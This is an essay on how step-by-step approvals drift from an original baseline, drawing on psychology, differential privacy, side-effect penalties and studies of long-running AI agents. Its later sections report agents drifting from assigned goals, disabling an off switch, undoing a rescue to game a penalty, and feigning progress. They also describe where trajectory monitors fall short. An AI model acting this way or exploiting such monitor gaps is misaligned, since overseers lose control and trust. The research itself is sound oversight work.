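This tendency to put more into a failing course is called escalation of commitment. Dustin Sleesman and colleagues combined decades of research on it in a 2012 meta-analysis and found that being responsible for the first decision does tend to make people invest more. Many other factors also influence how much they invest, including the money already spent and how close the project is to completion.

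In 2009, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues questioned whether responsibility was the cause. People who choose a division usually prefer it, but many who inherit someone else's choice would have picked the other one. When the researchers accounted for these preferences, the effect of responsibility largely disappeared. If they are right, a new approver who likes the project may be nearly as generous to it as the person who started it.

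Asking people to justify their record may also backfire. In *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, people who produced moral justifications after unethical conduct became more willing to behave unethically again, especially if being moral mattered less to their self-image. The evidence is limited because the first two studies used scenarios in which people only imagined the earlier conduct. Still, it is reason to be cautious about a common safeguard, the written justification for a new baseline, so if the sponsor writes the justification, someone else should judge it.

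### How the mix of cases shifts a standard

A reviewer's idea of what counts as a problem can shift even when the reviewer has no earlier commitment to defend. In 2018 David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues published experiments in which people looked at 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and at first half of them came from the blue end. For some participants that share then fell to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned people about it and offered them money to stay consistent. The same kind of shift occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical.

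This is almost the opposite of drift towards danger, because reviewers who rarely see a serious problem become stricter about mild ones. But when blue dots became more common in another version, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue. That is closer to the position of NASA's engineers in 1985, when O-ring erosion had become so frequent that each new instance looked ordinary.

Levari later argued that the effect comes from people's familiar habit of spreading their judgments over the range of examples they have seen. Other researchers found that people who were told after every dot whether they had been right did not widen their definition of blue as blue dots became rare. Replacing the reviewer would therefore help little if the newcomer learned the job from the same recent cases. It would probably be better to keep a set of reference cases classified at the start and occasionally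 mix some of them into the reviewer's work.

### Pennies in a jar

The experiment that most closely resembles the approval of gradual changes is also the least trustworthy of those described here. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed people photographs of a jar of pennies, each with somebody's estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that it was accurate to within 10%. In most versions they earned 4% of any estimate they approved. There was a 10% chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was outside the limit.

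The jar always held about $10. For one group, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other group, they rose by about 40 cents a round, passed the 10% limit in round 4, and reached $14 in round 11. From then on both groups saw the same estimates.

| Study | People | What approvers were paid for | Approved, gradual rise | Approved, sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
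| 1 | 76 | Approving | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Approving | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | Approving | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without | 75 | Taking part (fixed fee) | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | Judging correctly | 19% | 3% |

In the second study, participants also made their own estimates after round 12, which averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the other group. Gino and Bazerman took this as a sign that the slow rise had partly changed what people believed. In the third study, the gradual group decided faster, taking 5.6 seconds on average compared with 7.4, which Gino and Bazerman interpreted as a failure to notice the erosion. Alternatively, the participants may have been learning, since someone who can't count the coins may reasonably treat a series of plausible estimates as evidence of what is in the jar.

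Some of the numbers are odd. In the first study, approval in the gradual group rose from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, although the estimate was a cent lower. The paper suggests that approvers may have become less sensitive to repeated violations, but for this group round 11 was just another 40-cent rise. The significance test in the second study also treats the 43% and 12% as counts out of 100 judgments each, or 200 in all, but 74 people making two judgments each would make only 148. This looks like a mistake, and the result would still be strong if it were corrected.

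The greater problem is where the data came from. Harvard Business School opened an investigation in 2022 that lasted 18 months and, according to The Harvard Crimson, found that Francesca Gino had committed academic misconduct. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 (GBH News, *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). Gino denies the allegations and sued Harvard in 2023. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims (Chavez, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, 2026). Later that month she asked the judge to reconsider the breach of contract claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, 2026).

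The behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson made the public accusations on Data Colada, a blog on research methods. Their four posts, ending with *Data Falsificada (Part 4)* (2023), allege fraud in four of Gino's papers, but not in the 2009 paper. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled their data, Max Bazerman wrote that she was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the 2009 paper. He has never had access to the raw data and cannot reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, that it did not confirm the original finding, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. As an author he isn't an independent judge, but he had good reason to hope that the replication would succeed.

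Other teams have studied gradual wrongdoing in people's own conduct, rather than in how they review the conduct of others, and the results conflict. David Welsh and colleagues paid 73 students for solving mathematics problems. One group could earn $2.50 a problem throughout, another earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50, and a third had rewards that rose in stages from 25 cents, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill* reports that the researchers found people behave worse when temptation grows gradually. They also found that encouraging vigilance weakens the effect.

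Nils Köbis and colleagues found the reverse in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), which reports four experiments. In the first, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding for work. Some could bribe an official with a private holiday straight away, while others could invite him to a banquet first and offer the holiday later. The odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher when the holiday was available at once, according to Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*. The gradual route was no more expensive overall, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*. One possible reason for the result is that the gradual route required people to do something wrong twice, which gave them two chances to object.

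It is therefore unwise to assume that reviewers generally overlook slow change in another person's conduct. The evidence that people overlook it in pictures is firmer. In experiments by Daniel Simons and colleagues in 2000, viewers often missed a large change in a scene when it faded in over several seconds. Much of the danger in a step test doesn't depend on psychology, since the warehouse reviewer would have approved all ten increases even with a perfect memory.

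### Matching the remedy to the cause

If approvers are trying to stay consistent with their earlier answers, the natural remedy is a new reviewer who has not yet agreed to anything. That reviewer also needs the original baseline for comparison. After Challenger, NASA replaced the managers responsible, but their successors judged foam damage against the record they inherited.

When people fail to notice a gradual change, the remedy is to compare the current state with the start. In the penny experiment, people could have been shown the first photograph and its estimate beside the latest, so that they could see a similar heap of coins valued at $4 more. This comparison takes little effort and works whether or not the reviewer is new. But it would not have helped Staw's students, because they could already see the division's poor results.

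When people are defending an earlier choice, the approver should be someone other than the sponsor. Some evidence for this comes from outside the laboratory. Staw and two colleagues followed 132 California banks for nine years and reported in 1997 that banks were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans after senior managers left.

It is often hard to tell which cause is at work, and a series may involve all of them. One way to find out is to ask the approver, before she sees the file, how far the plan has already moved from the original. If her answer is badly wrong, she has lost track of the total. If it is right and she still wants to approve, a comparison with the original is unlikely to change her mind. Past results help separate the other two causes. In Staw's experiment, students did not give unusually large sums to a division they had chosen if it then did well. Defence of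 past choices therefore seems a better explanation for Vietnam, where officials knew that earlier steps had failed, than for the Shuttle before 1986, when every flight had returned safely.

When approval passes from a sponsor to someone else, the sponsor may anticipate the handover and try to avoid it. In a 2002 paper, Gerry McNamara and colleagues studied a bank that moved deteriorating loans to a different officer or monitored them more closely. They reported that this reduced over-commitment, as intended, but that loan officers seemed reluctant to give borrowers the poor ratings that would trigger these measures. Some of the loans that most needed a new reviewer may therefore not have reached one.

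## Limits on the running total: a thought experiment, privacy budgets and side-effect penalties

A series of approvals can go wrong even without poor memory, a wish for consistency or loyalty to an earlier choice. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who knows how far he has come and what lies ahead, and has a good reason for every step, yet ends up in a situation he would pay a fortune to escape.

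### Paid for each small increase in pain

The man wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may try the whole dial, but must then return to the setting he was on. He can then stay there or move up permanently by one setting for $10,000. If he accepts every offer, he will have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0. The philosopher Derek Parfit had written earlier about many torturers who each add a little to a victim's pain, but Quinn's man chooses only for himself, so divided responsibility can't explain the result.

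At setting 301 he would feel no worse than at 300 and would have $10,000 more, so he prefers 301. He would make the same choice to go up one setting at 0, 600 or 999. All thousand steps pass this step test, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains, his preferences form a loop, so he cannot rank the settings from best to worst. Many theorists consider such loops irrational because they let a person lose money by trading. Someone with looped preferences might pay a dollar to swap computer C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to get C back.

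Quinn answered that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it. When he gets there he will want to go one setting further, but he foresaw this when he made the plan, so it gives him no new reason to abandon it. This is a cumulative test with the limit fixed in advance, like the 20% limit on the warehouse floor.

Stephen White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this doesn't cover a man who never made a plan. If he trusts himself to stop in time and then takes every offer, he has broken no plan, but he has clearly gone wrong. White would judge him by the plans that would have been reasonable at the outset. The same standard could apply where approvers never set a limit, as when Congress authorized force in Vietnam without a ceiling on troops. But a critic who knows the outcome may find it too easy to say what the ceiling should have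 been.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) argue that the self-torturer doesn't need a plan. They compare him to someone writing a book. No single hour of work is essential, so the writer could always read one more newspaper article first, but if she did so every time, she would never write the book. Living a reasonably pain-free life is also a vague project. To achieve it, the man must refuse the money at some point before the pain becomes unacceptable, and he can reasonably refuse at a particular setting even though accepting looks better in isolation. On this view, a series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice is. Tenenbaum and Raffman see nothing irrational in his planning to stop at 25 but stopping at 26, still in acceptable comfort and $10,000 richer.

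Luke Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), replies that there must be a step that isn't worth taking, even if nobody can say which. He likens the case to the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to make a heap stop being a heap, although removing enough of them must. In his simplified model, each payment is worth 5 units and the pain grows by about a third at each setting. The tenth step adds about 4.3 units of pain and the eleventh about 5.8, so the man should stop at 10. Real preferences are less exact, so the best stopping point becomes a blurred range, and the man should stop somewhere within it.

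Elson's model assumes that each increase hurts slightly, and he admits that imperceptible increases remain a problem for every theory. His answer also suits some risks poorly. Tenenbaum and Raffman consider a smoker for whom every cigarette carries the same small chance of causing cancer. The hundredth cigarette is then as worthwhile as the first, so there is no turning point, and someone who judges them one at a time should smoke either all of them or none. But it seems reasonable to smoke a few and stop.

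Quinn's advice is the most useful for an organisation. If reviewers are only permitted to refuse at any step, each can leave it to the next. With a fixed limit, the reviewer who receives the request that would exceed it has to refuse. The warehouse manager may rightly complain that 19% or 21% might have worked as well as 20%. That is a reason to choose the number before anyone has a request pending, but not to go without one.

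### Counting the loss of privacy

Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for releasing statistics about people, includes a cumulative limit of this kind. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced the standard in 2006. It addresses the privacy risk of combining statistics. If a company reports that 40 employees have an illness, then reports 39 after one person leaves, neither number identifies anybody, but together they reveal that person's diagnosis.

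The remedy is to add random noise to every answer. A method M meets the standard if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set of possible answers S,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

The number ε (epsilon) measures privacy loss, so a smaller value means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, no answer can be more than about 10.5% more likely with a person's data than without it. If an outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that someone is in the database, one answer can raise that estimate to at most about 1.1%.

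For a simple count, ε = 0.1 requires enough noise to make the answer wrong by 10 on average. But if an analyst asks the same question 100 times and gets fresh noise each time, most of the errors cancel out, and the average of the answers is typically wrong by only about 1, which is roughly how much one person can change the count.

The basic composition rule deals with this by adding the losses. Each answer can multiply the outsider's odds by at most e^0.1, so 100 answers have a total epsilon of 10 and can multiply the odds by at most e^10, or about 22,000. That could raise a 1% suspicion to more than 99%.

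Adding gives a safe limit but usually overstates the loss, because the noise makes some answers point towards the truth and others away from it. In 2010, Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan published the advanced composition rule, which takes account of this. For k queries that each have loss ε, the total is

ε_total = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

Here δ (delta) is roughly the small probability that the loss exceeds the stated total. With 100 queries at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the first term is about 4.8 and the second about 1.05, for a total of about 5.9.

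| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Total by the basic rule | Total by the advanced rule, δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 25.7 |

At these values, the advanced rule gives the lower total from the 29th query on. With a budget of 6, the basic rule would allow 60 queries, and the advanced rule would allow 104 if the data holder accepts the slack.

### Stopping when the budget runs out

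The advanced rule, as first proved, requires the data holder to fix the number of queries and the loss from each beforehand. In practice, an analyst often chooses her next question, and how precise an answer she needs, after seeing the last result. In 2016 Ryan Rogers and colleagues introduced privacy filters to handle this. Before each query is answered, a filter adds that query's loss to the earlier losses and refuses the query if the total would exceed the budget. They also described privacy odometers, which keep a running total but set no limit. NASA's August 1985 briefing on O-ring damage was something like an odometer, but NASA had no filter. In 2023 Justin Whitehouse and colleagues showed that a filter can match the advanced rule's totals even when the analyst makes these choices as she goes.

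A filter enforces a budget, but people choose the budget's size and may make it very large. The US Census Bureau set a total epsilon of 19.61 for the 2020 data that states use to draw electoral districts. In the worst case, this allows a factor of more than 300 million, so the formal guarantee alone provides little protection, although a real attacker would probably learn much less. The Bureau was under pressure from people who needed accurate figures for small areas.

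A company can also reset the budget. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues examined the software that collected data from users of Apple's Mac computers. Each item sent had an epsilon of only 1 or 2, but the system permitted a total of up to 16 a day. Apple renewed this allowance daily, so the permitted total could reach 480 after a month. Apple disputed how the researchers added up different kinds of data. Even so, the daily renewal was clearly rebaselining, and it was questionable because an outsider keeps what he learned on earlier days.

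One organisation's filter also does not cover another's releases. If a hospital and an insurer each publish statistics about the same patients with an epsilon of 1, the patients' combined loss can reach 2, and usually nobody tracks that total.

### Choosing a baseline for side effects

The idea of penalizing an AI system for its distance from a baseline comes from research on side effects. An agent that learns from rewards may break a vase on its way across a room if the reward depends only on reaching the other side. Designers can't list everything the agent should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general penalty on change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts β × d from the reward at each step, where d is the distance between the current state and a baseline state, and β sets how much that distance matters.

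Their measure of distance, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(x; b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0).

Here x is the current state, b is the baseline state, N is the number of possible states, and R(b, s) is how easily the agent could get from b to a state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a computer holds three folders that the agent can delete but not restore. The folders can be present or missing in eight combinations, and at the start the agent can reach all eight. After deleting one folder it can reach only four, so the distance from the start is 4/8.

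In 2019 Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a broader measure, attainable utility, which tracks how much the agent's ability to achieve other goals has changed, averaged over a set of those goals. It usually counts gains in ability as well as losses, which can matter for safety. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents penalized only for losses disabled their own off switch, while those penalized for any change did not.

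Both measures need a baseline. The obvious choice is the starting state, which corresponds to the original baseline in the human cases. With this baseline, the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simple grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Agents using either measure took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while agents with no penalty scored 0.8.

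A second baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can encourage the agent to undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that was carrying it toward destruction. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

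To avoid this, researchers recompute the second baseline at every step, asking what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing the rescue. But this stepwise baseline alone misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next comparison, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also compare simulated futures with and without the agent's latest action, assuming it does nothing more in either case.

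With this correction, the stepwise baseline worked well in their tests with both measures. But the agent's earlier actions are still included on both sides of each comparison, so they cancel out. In the folder example, the first deletion removes four of the eight combinations, the second removes two more and the third removes one. The distances are 4/8, 2/8 and 1/8, so each loss looks smaller than the last, although nothing is left after the third.

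The penalties are still part of the agent's total reward, but large enough earnings can outweigh them. Suppose each deletion earns 3 and β is 8, which makes the penalties 4, 2 and 1. Deleting one folder isn't worthwhile, but deleting all three earns 9 and incurs only 7 in penalties, so an agent that plans ahead will delete all three. A filter with a budget of 5/8 would allow the first deletion and refuse the second, however much it earned.

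The stepwise baseline also gives the agent little reason to prevent delayed harm from its own actions. In a 2020 essay, Krakovna described an agent that opens a door on its way out, letting in wind that will break a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't earn back any of that penalty. Doing nothing also isn't always safe. If an agent driving on a winding road stopped steering, the car would crash, so compared with inaction, spilling coffee on the seats would carry no penalty.

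All these results come from tiny simulated worlds. Calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which isn't feasible in much larger worlds. In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility in SafeLife, a set of more complex simulated environments, and found that measuring the change in the agent's ability to achieve a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects. That makes the method more practical but doesn't settle which baseline to use.

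### Why the steps bound the distance but not the harm

A supervisor can limit total distance from the start even if she has only a record of the steps. She needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C directly is never further than going through B:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C).

Let s₀ be the original baseline and s₁ to sₙ the states after each approved change. After two changes, the inequality gives d(s₀, s₂) ≤ d(s₀, s₁) + d(s₁, s₂). After a third, d(s₀, s₃) ≤ d(s₀, s₂) + d(s₂, s₃), and replacing d(s₀, s₂) with the limit already found shows that the distance is at most the sum of all three steps. Repeating this for each new change gives

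d(s₀, sₙ) ≤ d(s₀, s₁) + d(s₁, s₂) + … + d(sₙ₋₁, sₙ).

So if the approved steps add up to no more than a deviation budget B, the final state is within B of the start. In the folder example, the steps add up to 7/8, which is exactly the distance from start to end. Someone supervising an AI system that carries out a plan in stages could use the same sum.

A running total must measure every step in the same units. The warehouse's ten increases of 4% seem to add up to 40%, but the load actually grew by 48% because each percentage referred to a different load. The total would be correct if the reviewer recorded every increase in kilograms or as a share of the original load. Each step must also include its delayed effects, since a vase just placed on a conveyor belt has moved only a few inches but may later fall off the end.

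The sum of the steps can greatly overstate the distance from the starting point. Someone who walks three miles out and three miles back has used six miles of budget and ends where he started. A strict budget on steps therefore discourages people from undoing a mistake, because undoing it uses more of the budget. A supervisor who still has the original baseline can avoid this by measuring the distance from it directly.

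The running total also measures distance rather than harm. If each additional unit of change could add at most a fixed amount of harm L, whatever had happened before, a budget of B would limit total harm to L × B. The warehouse floor doesn't meet this condition, because the ninth small increase makes it collapse.

A running total also fails when changes interact. An engineer might approve deleting an old backup because the live database is working, while a colleague approves wiping the live disk because there is a backup. Either change alone loses no data, and a budget that counts altered disks records two small steps, but together they destroy the data. Relative reachability would do better, because the second change makes the data unrecoverable and so would receive a far larger penalty than the first. But this works only if the agent's model of the world includes the fact that both disks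 hold the same data. On the 737 MAX, the people who assessed MCAS missed a similar connection between the software and a single sensor.

Differential privacy largely avoids this problem because its definition covers everything anyone could learn from all the answers together, by any method. If two answers reveal more together than separately, the total already accounts for it. Nobody has a comparable definition for marshes, aircraft or military campaigns, so these still need re-reviews, even when the running total is far below its limit.

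## AI agents on long tasks: drifting goals and routine approvals

An AI agent is a language model, a program trained to produce text, connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands or buying shares. Some agents now work through tasks of hundreds of steps. The original baseline is the task that a person authorized at the start. The agent can drift from that task, and the person supervising the agent can stop examining what she approves.

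### A fund manager under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a fictional investment fund. The agent's standing instructions (the system prompt) set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step represented three months, and at each one the agent received new prices and bought or sold shares. The researchers then pushed it towards the opposite goal, profit, with news of successful competitors and emails from unhappy investors. No message told the agent to change its goal, but once it started to drift, it received articles praising the new strategy.

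The researchers compared each run with an undisturbed run by the same model. If the agent put 80% of its available money into low-emission shares when undisturbed and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Agents told to maximise profit finished with average scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions finished with scores between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger prompt, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other, removed nearly all the drift. But real instructions rarely rule out other goals so explicitly. A human fund manager might also take investors' complaints into account, so part of the measured drift could be a reasonable reading of a loosely worded goal.

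In a second, harder experiment, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions and sell the high-emission shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), although it sometimes failed to sell a few of the high-emission ones. The other agents were also worse at selling unsuitable shares than at buying suitable ones.

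Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, which suggests that distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the exchanges but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. They concluded that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but called the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, an agent's past actions can become its working standard, much as the "experience base" did for the O-rings.

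### Taking over a run that has already drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right − wrong) / total,

where "right" is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, "wrong" is the money in shares that work against it, and "total" is the whole budget. A score of 0 means that all the money is in the right place, and 1 that all of it is in the wrong place. Because the score describes the current portfolio, an agent can recover from an earlier lapse.

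The newer models hardly drifted under the original pressure. The researchers then gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and had them continue it for ten steps.

| Test | Result for the newer models |
|---|---|
| 30 steps of trading under pressure | Practically no drift |
| Taking over from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps under pressure | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the goal |
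| Taking over after GPT-4o mini had failed to switch back from a 32-step temporary goal | Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift |

In the last of these tests, most models identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. Suppose an agent takes over $90 million of the wrong shares and buys $10 million of the right ones in each of four quarters. A supervisor who reviewed only the new purchases would approve all four, but the drift score would be 0.69. She would see the problem only if she compared the whole portfolio with the original goal.

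Asking the agent what it is trying to do may not reveal the problem either. The question would have been a useful check in the 2025 experiments, where models that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal at the end. But the newer models could often state the right goal and still fail to act on it.

Some of this drift may come from unclear instructions. When Menon and colleagues dropped an explicit requirement to use the entire budget, including existing holdings, GPT-5 mini no longer kept perfectly to the goal. But clear instructions were not always enough. In another test, they changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, and two of the models, Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently continued with the old one. A supervisor who approves a revised plan therefore needs to check that the agent has switched to it.

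The researchers also tested agents in a simulated emergency room. The agents were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patients' deaths put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. However, the score counts treating the sickest first as drift, so a low score means that an agent followed its instructions, even if most people would have preferred it to abandon them.

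Both studies used artificial tasks with two opposed goals and an obvious right answer. Menon and colleagues ran each trading test only ten times, and the takeovers under pressure all continued the same GPT-4o mini run. Companies have since released newer models than any of those tested. The experiments show that an agent that keeps to its goal when working alone can still continue another agent's drift after taking over its work, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The finding is relevant when a user changes models halfway through a task or one agent hands work to another.

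*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports more dramatic figures, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% among agents that have drifted. These figures are projections from 847 simulated workflows, not observations of working agents. The reported success of the proposed remedies comes from the same simulation. The paper may help researchers decide what to measure, but it is not evidence of how common drift is.

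The basic causes of failure on long tasks remain unsettled. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers and found it unclear how much of an agent's reliability comes from the model and how much from its "harness", the surrounding software that runs its tools, stores its memory and handles errors. A result for a model in one harness may therefore not apply in another. They also warn that researchers may train and evaluate agents with similar assumptions about what counts as progress, so an evaluation could miss the same mistakes as the training. They leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks. Without such a theory, a supervisor cannot calculate how many steps an agent can safely take before someone checks it.

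### Why OpenAI paused a long-running model

OpenAI had a related problem with a model it had trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited use by OpenAI's staff revealed kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from these failures, trained the model to behave better over long tasks, gave users more visibility and control, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions (trajectories).

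OpenAI explains that persistence makes such models useful but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which tests designed for shorter tasks may miss. Suppose, for example, that each action has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being seriously wrong, independently of the others. A hundred test tasks of ten actions each would reveal the problem less than 10% of the time (1 − 0.9999^1,000), but a single run of 5,000 actions would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one such action (1 − 0.9999^5,000). Longer tests and monitoring the model in use would both help.

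Monitoring whole sequences can also catch actions that are acceptable separately but not together. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so a developer must be able to intervene, pause a model or go back to an earlier version. By its own account, the company withdrew access and changed what it measured before allowing limited use again, which was a clearer decision to stop than NASA made about foam.

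### Is this still the authorized task?

Monitoring a whole sequence of actions requires a standard for judging it. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) propose "ontological trust", which an agent keeps as long as its run so far still corresponds to the task the user authorized. They divide this trust into three parts: role (whether the agent stays within what it may do), goal (whether it pursues the objective it received) and evidence (whether it bases its actions on the request and on what it has observed). An agent asked to correct one setting might go on to review the entire configuration. Each file it opens may look relevant given the previous one, although the user never asked for a review.

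The researchers first tried to detect drift from individual steps, using nine measures with each of three language models. The best combination reached 73.5% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation of sound from drifting behaviour. When they scored runs from the same collection on role, goal and evidence, they got above 97% with all three models.

Those scores came after the runs had ended, so the researchers also built a monitor that works during a run. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the request into a list of what the agent must accomplish and what would count as proof. After each step, the language model records, among other things, whether the agent has widened its scope or added support for its claims. Fixed formulas turn these records into deviations from the authorized role, goal and evidence, each between 0 and 1, and combine them into a single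 score, uₜ. The score gets an extra increase if all three deviations exceed 0.40. The monitor also keeps a running total,

sₜ = γ × sₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where γ (gamma) determines how much of the previous total carries over. It raises an alarm if either the latest score or the total is too high, or if other rules call for intervention.

The test is cumulative in that the monitor compares every step with the original task. But if γ is below 1, earlier deviations count for less and less in the total. With γ at 0.8, for example, a constant deviation of 0.1 could never push the total above 0.5, however long the run. An agent that strayed slightly and stayed there might never set off that alarm, whereas one that kept moving away would raise uₜ itself.

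He and colleagues tested the monitor on 248 runs based on tasks in desktop computing, company finances and clinical records. Of these, 80 were sound, 81 began soundly and then drifted, and 87 showed "pseudo-consistency", in which an agent appears to make progress but relies on weak evidence, leaves something undone or continues after finishing. For ordinary drift, the two larger language models scored above 93% in every field on F1, which combines the share of drifting runs caught with the share of alarms that were right. They left at least 95.8% of the sound runs unflagged. When the researchers paired the same run with a different task, the monitor's scores rose sharply, which is good evidence that it was comparing the run with the task and not just looking for odd behaviour.

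Pseudo-consistency was much harder to detect, with a median F1 of 18.2% across all fields and models. The best model reached 98.4% on desktop tasks, because a finished task usually leaves a visible change on the computer and any further actions stand out. In finance and medicine, the agents mostly read documents and reasoned about them, so pointless checking was hard to tell from careful checking. The researchers argue that a different alarm threshold can't fix this, because the record lacks the necessary evidence.

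The runs averaged 7.9 steps, so the experiment is weak evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps. The researchers also constructed the drifting runs themselves, and real drift may have no clear starting point. The larger models raised false alarms on at most 4.2% of sound runs in any field. At that rate, 1,000 sound runs would cause about 42 false alarms. If real drift is rare, most alarms would be false, and a supervisor might learn to dismiss them.

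### Approving almost everything

People already approve most permission requests from coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives the figure as 97%.

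A high acceptance rate alone reveals little about how well people review requests, because a perfect reviewer would accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic tested how people respond to harmful requests in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though the dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

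This fall fits fatigue, although the people who had already answered 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose and perhaps less reason to look closely. Anthropic also used the results to support replacing manual approval with its own automatic check. The exact percentages may not apply to ordinary users, but the testers did so poorly that it would be unwise to treat an approval as proof that somebody had examined the command.

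Users paid more attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections probably reflected taste, and a plan is easy to change before work starts. Still, the contrast suggests that people will use their judgement when a decision seems large enough to deserve it. They may therefore scrutinise a plan carefully but barely check later departures from it.

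Many users have stopped answering individual requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A user who writes such a rule approves once and sets no limit on the total, as Congress did in the Tonkin Gulf Resolution.

### Could the trust be justified?

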